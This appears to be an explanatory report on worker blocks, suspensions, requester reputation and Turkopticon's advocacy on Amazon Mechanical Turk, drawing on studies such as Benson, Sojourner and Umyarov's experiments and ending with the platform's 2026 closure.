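Some requesters blocked workers for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. Researchers often needed to stop people from taking the same survey twice, and a block did that. Turkopticon's (2014) guidelines asked requesters not to use blocks this way because blocks could lead to a worker's suspension, which in most cases amounted to a permanent ban.

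A custom qualification could keep a worker out of the same HITs as a block, with less risk to the worker because it left no block on their record. The requester created a label such as "took my survey", gave it to everyone who had taken part and opened the next HIT only to workers without it. Hara and colleagues found a qualification named "Blocked" on 145,782 HITs. They did not say how it worked, but the name suggests that someone used it to keep workers out.

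Jonathan Robinson blocked some workers for poor and inconsistent answers when he was a new requester in 2012. As he recalled in *How to Create a Universal Exclude Worker List*, workers complained, his Turkopticon rating suffered and he reversed the blocks. He later recommended exclusion lists instead, though his article promoted a commercial tool for making them. Exclusion lists protected workers' accounts, but they could be harder to detect. If the requester also hid the HIT, an excluded worker might never know they had missed it.

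### Suspensions

A suspension was Amazon's own decision, and it cut the worker off from every requester. Amazon's *MTurk Worker Tips* (2019) listed the common grounds: giving a false location, running several accounts, sharing an account, and using scripts or careless answers in place of human judgement. Amazon usually warned people first, but could close accounts without warning if it believed somebody had created many of them to manipulate the site.

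Unlike blocked workers, suspended workers could formally appeal. Amazon's *How do I resolve issues with my Mechanical Turk account?* said they would receive an email with the reason and instructions for appealing. In its 2020 post, Amazon promised a separate investigation of each appeal and reported that investigators reviewed 99% of flagged activity within 18 hours. It did not say how many appeals succeeded. On the workers' forum, one person described getting an account back after several days of emails, while another received a form reply saying "Your account will not be re-opened."

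Amazon could also lock workers out for reasons unconnected with their work. On 16 May 2024, Amazon began notifying some US workers that it had suspended their Amazon Payments accounts and that they could not use Mechanical Turk until it resolved the problem. Computer Weekly's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suspended without explanation* (2024) reports that a larger wave of suspensions followed in late August. Turkopticon posted a form for affected workers on 25 August and had 305 responses by the end of the first week of September. When the article appeared, the group had confirmed that 146 people had their accounts back.

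The workers suspected a fault in the payments system but never found a common cause. They could still shop on Amazon. One 68-year-old man told Turkopticon that he could not pay for food or rent. Amazon staff advised some workers to open new accounts, although its rules allowed only one per person. Those who did so lost all their qualifications, and anyone aiming for 5,000 approvals faced roughly another 195 hours of work. Computer Weekly knew of two workers who followed the advice and then had their new accounts banned.

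Amazon told Computer Weekly that the problem had affected "a relatively small subset" of workers and that it had resolved every case. It disputed Turkopticon's reinstatement figures and suggested that the trouble had started later than 16 May, but declined to clarify the dates. It did not identify a cause or say how many people it had locked out. Turkopticon's 305 responses are not a reliable total either, because the group could not reach every worker.

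Amazon suspended Krista Pawloski, the Turkopticon organiser, in an earlier round of lockouts in January 2024, even though she had completed almost a million HITs with about 140 rejections. She told 404 Media, in *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They're Locked Out of Their Work*, that she had up to $200 in her account but could not log in to check the exact amount.

Irani, who worked with Turkopticon's organisers on her research, argues that trapping workers' earnings in this way is wage theft. The charge is strongest for rewards that requesters had already approved, because the worker had done the job and the requester had paid for it. Amazon reserved the right in its *Acceptable Use Policy* to withhold funds when it suspected misuse, but its reply about the 2024 lockouts did not accuse those workers of any. If Amazon did restore every account, the workers presumably got their balances late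 instead of losing them.

Suspended workers also lost the income they would have earned while locked out. Irani describes a mother and son whose accounts Amazon suspended because they used the same home internet connection. Amazon admitted its mistake after Turkopticon intervened, and gave the mother a $10 gift card for two weeks without work. Irani proposes that platforms use a wrongly suspended worker's past income to estimate what they would have earned, and pay them that amount plus something for the distress and the time spent getting the account back. Amazon already had the earnings records needed to do this.

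## What workers could know about requesters, and who held requesters to account

Information asymmetry exists when one side of a deal knows more than the other about something that affects the deal's value. On Mechanical Turk, requesters had this advantage before a task began. They could screen workers by approval rating, number of approved HITs, location and test results, or pay Amazon to select workers by age or income. Further tools, which Jeff Barr announced on the AWS blog, showed requesters who was doing their work and how well.

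Workers saw the requester's name, which could be a pseudonym, along with a short description, the reward, the time limit and the number of HITs available. They could often preview the task, though Silberman and Irani (2016), in *Operating an Employer Reputation System*, noted that a preview might be "entirely uninformative". For most of the platform's life, Amazon did not tell workers how often a requester had rejected work or how long a HIT usually took. A 25-cent reward came to $7.50 an hour if the job took two minutes and $1.50 if it took ten.

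Savage, Chiang and colleagues wrote in *Becoming the Super Turker* (2020) that this had started to change in July 2019, when Amazon announced a new feature. But they found that Amazon still gave no information about a task's hourly wage or completion time. By 2022, workers could see a requester's approval rate, the share of submitted work that the requester had approved.

The requester approval rate also did not show whether rejections were fair. A rate of 90% could belong to a careful requester who had attracted spammers or to one who cheated every tenth worker. The rate also described only past behaviour. AI Insights still had a 99% rate when workers rushed into the batches that it then rejected. In its 2022 open letter, Turkopticon complained of requesters who rejected work with vague feedback, "only for the approval rating to disappear from the platform" without explanation. Workers who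 looked up such a requester afterwards would have had no rate to warn them. Turkopticon did not say how often this happened.

### Workers as a computing service

Requesters had plenty of data about workers but seldom had to deal with them as people. Irani and Silberman argued in *Turkopticon* (2013) that this distance was part of what Amazon was selling. In 2006 Jeff Bezos described the service as "human-as-a-service". A requester using the API could send out thousands of tasks and collect the answers without speaking to a worker, just as a programmer can rent a server without knowing who maintains it. Irani and Silberman thought this helped requesters see themselves as builders of new technology rather than as employers who had to worry about working conditions.

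Requesters could also use software to decide who got paid. In one arrangement that Silberman and Irani describe, two workers label the same photograph. If they agree, the requester's program pays both. If they disagree, the program sends the photograph to a third worker, pays the two whose labels match and doesn't pay the other, although nobody has checked whether that worker was right.

Several requesters told Irani that they had about a thousand workers each and could not afford to answer messages. Dahn Tamir, a large-scale requester, said that reading an email cost more than the task had paid. The head of a crowdsourcing startup treated complaints as a sign that his software might be marking answers wrongly. If enough workers complained, his team would look into revising the software, but it rarely reversed its earlier decisions.

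Irani formally interviewed only four requesters, though she spoke informally with many more, and the two researchers admitted they had begun with a strong bias against this kind of work. Their argument explains why Amazon's standard advice to workers, to write to the requester, so often failed. It doesn't show that Amazon set out to harm workers, since any system that lets one person hire thousands in a few hours will leave little room for personal contact.

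### How Turkopticon worked

Irani and Silberman posted a HIT asking workers what they would put in a "Workers' Bill of Rights". Of the 67 who answered, 35 felt that requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily, and 26 wanted faster payment. Irani and Silberman used the answers to design Turkopticon. The question prompted complaints, so the answers are a poor measure of how common unfair rejection was.

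Turkopticon's browser add-on displayed other workers' ratings of a requester inside Amazon's list of HITs. Reviewers scored requesters from 1 to 5 on communication, pay for the time HITs took, fairness in approving or rejecting work, and speed of payment. Average scores below 2 appeared in red, those between 2 and 3 in yellow and those above 3 in green. Workers could click through to written reviews. Turkopticon later replaced the pay score with hourly earnings, partly because workers in different countries had different ideas of good pay.

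By January 2016, workers had posted 290,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters. Only about 1,000 people posted in an average month, and most of them wrote a single review. Workers had some reason not to post, because a good review could attract other workers to a limited supply of HITs that the reviewer might have wanted.

High-earning workers paid close attention to the ratings. Savage and colleagues surveyed 68 workers who had completed more than 10,000 HITs and earned more than the US minimum wage. Of these, 88% used Turkopticon, TurkerView or a similar tool, and 78% considered Turkopticon's fairness score very or extremely important. In a two-week experiment, beginners who followed a method drawn from these workers' habits earned more than beginners who received no guidance.

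In 2016, Turkopticon's founders, Silberman and Irani, wrote that workers argued viciously over how to review "properly", and that the site attracted insults, sexism, racism, baseless accusations and occasional threats. Their attempts at moderation had mostly caused more trouble, and they worried that a small group of operators held too much power over the site. Turkopticon later introduced a second version, largely to reduce conflict over the fairness and pay scores and to give moderators less to do.

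Those moderators were unpaid. Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov's 2018 working paper, *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, describes a site with no revenue, maintained by volunteers, where anyone could post any review.

### What a good rating was worth

The published version of *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, 2020) tested whether these unverified reviews gave workers useful information. One research assistant used Turkopticon to choose HITs from requesters with good ratings, bad ratings or no reviews, in random order. A second assistant did the work without seeing the ratings, so could not try harder for better-rated requesters.

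| Requester's ratings | HITs submitted | Rejected | Average wait for a decision | Effective hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 223 | 3 (1.3%) | 1.7 days | $2.83 |
| None | 164 | 7 (4.3%) | 2.3 days | $1.96 |
| Bad | 211 | 15 (7.1%) | 3.7 days | $1.99 |

The effective wage, which counts a rejected HIT as paying nothing, was about 40% higher with well-rated requesters, even though requesters with good and bad ratings both advertised an average of about 28 cents per HIT. Benson and colleagues attributed about 80% of the gap to the longer time that other requesters' tasks took and 20% to rejections.

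That calculation leaves out the effect on the worker's approval rating. If a worker did HITs only for badly rated requesters and they rejected 7.1% of the work, the worker's rating would settle at about 93%, too low for any HIT that required 95%. With well-rated requesters, it would settle at almost 99%. These figures are rough because they are based on a small number of rejections of one person's work. They may also make the badly rated requesters look better than they were, because some of their HITs were too broken to submit.

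In a second experiment, Benson and colleagues invented 36 requesters with names such as Mark Kelly and Joseph Warren. On Turkopticon, they posted good reviews for 12 of them and bad reviews for another 12, all copied from reviews of real requesters, and left the other 12 unrated. Over three days, the invented requesters took hour-long turns offering 20 cents for picking out the alcoholic drinks on a grocery receipt.

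Well-rated requesters received completed work 84% faster than badly rated ones and about 35% faster than unrated ones. (The paper's introduction gives the second figure as about 50%, but its main estimates do not support that.) The work was about equally accurate in all three groups. Using an earlier estimate of how workers respond to pay, Benson and colleagues calculated that a badly rated requester would have had to offer 59 cents to attract workers as quickly as a well-rated one offering 20 cents.

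The bad reviews were unusually unanimous, so the penalty for an ordinary bad reputation was probably smaller. The experiment also showed how easily somebody could plant false reviews, although a worker noticed the similarities on the third day and listed the suspicious requesters on Reddit. The main estimates therefore exclude the final 12 hours. Silberman and Irani called the experiment "ethically fraught but instructive".

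Benson and colleagues also looked at seven occasions when Turkopticon's servers went down, for an average of 10.5 hours. They used records of how quickly HITs disappeared from the marketplace to compare these outages with the surrounding weeks. During the outages, well-rated requesters who rarely posted work lost workers, while those who posted frequently gained them. Badly rated requesters saw little change, presumably because their workers weren't checking Turkopticon. The outages were too short to show what would happen if the site closed permanently.

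### When reputation could replace enforcement

The 2018 working paper also sets out when a requester would find it worthwhile to keep paying, even though nobody could force them to. Let *y* be the value of a finished task to the requester and *w* the reward. Let *δ* be the weight the requester gives to the next round of work compared with this one. A share *p* of workers use the reputation site, and each of the others has a chance *v* of knowing the requester's record anyway. Paying is worthwhile if:

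(p + v − pv)(y − w)/(1 − δ) ≥ y

The first bracket is the share of workers who know the requester's record. The left side is what an honest requester can expect to gain over time, and the right side is what a dishonest one gains by keeping one piece of work without paying for it.

Suppose a 25-cent task is worth 40 cents to the requester, δ is 0.9, and workers know the requester only through Turkopticon. If 55% of workers use the site, honesty is worth 82.5 cents to the requester and cheating is worth 40 cents. If only 20% use it, honesty is worth 30 cents, less than cheating. A requester who plans to post only once has a δ of zero, so honesty is worth at most 15 cents however many workers check the reviews.

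The 55% is realistic, since 55 of 100 workers mentioned Turkopticon when Benson and colleagues asked how they judged unfamiliar requesters. But workers without information refuse to work for unknown requesters in the model, while many on the real platform accepted the work, which is how badly rated requesters still got their tasks done. New workers who had not heard of Turkopticon were therefore the most exposed to these requesters. Even regular users could not look up a requester nobody had reviewed, and unrated requesters in the audit paid as badly as those with bad ratings.

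Requesters could also abandon a bad reputation by opening another account, although Amazon made this harder on 27 July 2014, when it began requiring a legal name, a physical address and a US tax number. A bad review could warn other workers, but it did not get the reviewer paid or remove the rejection from their record.

### Amazon's oversight of requesters

In her In These Times essay, Krista Pawloski wrote that there was "no oversight", and that requesters could refuse payment "with no repercussions". Amazon, however, had said in early 2020 that it investigated requesters whose rejections and blocks appeared unusually high, to make sure they were not penalising workers unfairly. It also said that it might warn or remove requesters who broke its rules, and that they could appeal.

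Amazon did not say what happened to a requester if an investigation found that the rejections were unfair. It promised to suspend requesters with more than one violation, but its example was posting adult content without the required qualification. Rejecting work without good cause also violated the Participation Agreement, so the suspension rule could have covered it. But Amazon gave no example of a requester losing an account over rejections, and did not say how many requesters it had warned or removed.

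The AI Insights case suggests that Amazon sometimes investigated, though most of the rejections in that case stood. An Amazon representative asked Turkopticon for the requester's new name, even though Amazon had been collecting requesters' legal names and tax numbers for eight years and should have been better placed than a group of workers to find it.

According to Amazon's FAQs, workers could report a HIT for breaking Amazon's policies through a link on the HIT. This was awkward for workers complaining about a rejection, because the batch might no longer be available by the time the rejection arrived. In the 2022 letter, Turkopticon also described a requester who told workers that their contract was with Amazon and that Amazon should therefore face the consequences. Amazon's agreement stated that Amazon was not a party to the transaction.

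Amazon could lose money when requesters refused to pay workers. The 2018 working paper notes that requesters paid Amazon's fee when they approved work, and by 2016 that fee was between 20% and 45% of the reward. At 20%, Amazon missed out on 5 cents whenever a requester rejected a 25-cent assignment. It collected the fee on the replacement if the requester threw the answer away and had somebody else redo the task, but it lost the fee for good if the requester secretly kept the answer.

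Amazon therefore had only a weak financial reason to discourage the most dishonest rejections. Five cents would not pay for an investigation, and Amazon would have lost a lot of future fees if a large requester left after a dispute.

### The reforms workers asked for

In Turkopticon's petition *End the Harm of Mass Rejections*, which reached 1,000 signatures, workers acknowledged that there were bad workers and asked Amazon to limit the damage from rejections rather than abolish them. If a requester rejected everything, only the first 10 rejections in a day, for example, would count against a worker's approval rating, though the worker would still lose the pay for all of them.

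Under Amazon's rules, a worker with a 99% rating from 1,000 assignments who received 50 rejections in one day needed 4,950 straight approvals to return to 99%. With the limit, if 10 of those rejections counted and the other 40 were left out of the calculation, the rating would fall only to 98% and the worker would need 990 approvals to recover.

Under the proposal, a requester could still have done the full damage by spreading the 50 rejections over five days, and one who approved a few assignments might not have counted as having rejected everything. The limit would also have protected a spammer who submitted hundreds of junk answers to one batch. Amazon could have lifted the limit when it found that a worker had cheated, but somebody would have had to review the case.

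Turkopticon argued that requesters would benefit too, especially new ones without ratings, because workers would be less afraid to try them. The experiment with invented requesters gives this some support, since unrated requesters attracted work more slowly than well-rated ones. The petition's other demand was for Amazon to consult a coalition of worker forums about solutions.

Benson and colleagues suggested that Amazon show workers each requester's rejection rate and average past wages, or build its own rating system. The requester approval rate met part of the first suggestion. But a platform's own rating system can be unreliable. On oDesk, a freelance marketplace later renamed Upwork, employers and workers rated each other, and research cited by Benson and colleagues found that both sides gave inflated scores for strategic reasons.

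Amazon met Turkopticon's organisers, but according to the 2022 letter, the solution Mechanical Turk's managers proposed at one meeting was the existing article on when requesters should reject work. Turkopticon replied that other marketplaces had better ways of handling complaints and appeals, though it didn't name any. In July 2026, two months before the platform closed, Amazon still told workers in its FAQs to contact the requester about a rejected assignment.

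### What organisers said at the closure

Kauffman, who became a Turkopticon organiser in 2020, wrote on 1 September 2026 that workers had been expected to bear the platform's risks "while having little power over its rules". She objected to Amazon giving them about a month to replace income some had relied on for many years. She also blamed the US government, which had no comprehensive federal law protecting data workers. In her view, Congress paid attention to what AI might do to conventional jobs but neglected the people whose work AI systems already depended on.

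Pawloski called the closure "bittersweet, but not unexpected". She wrote that Turkopticon had helped more than 1,000 workers overturn mistaken suspensions in the past few years, and that its database held more than half a million reviews of requesters. The group had already begun to support data workers on competing platforms.
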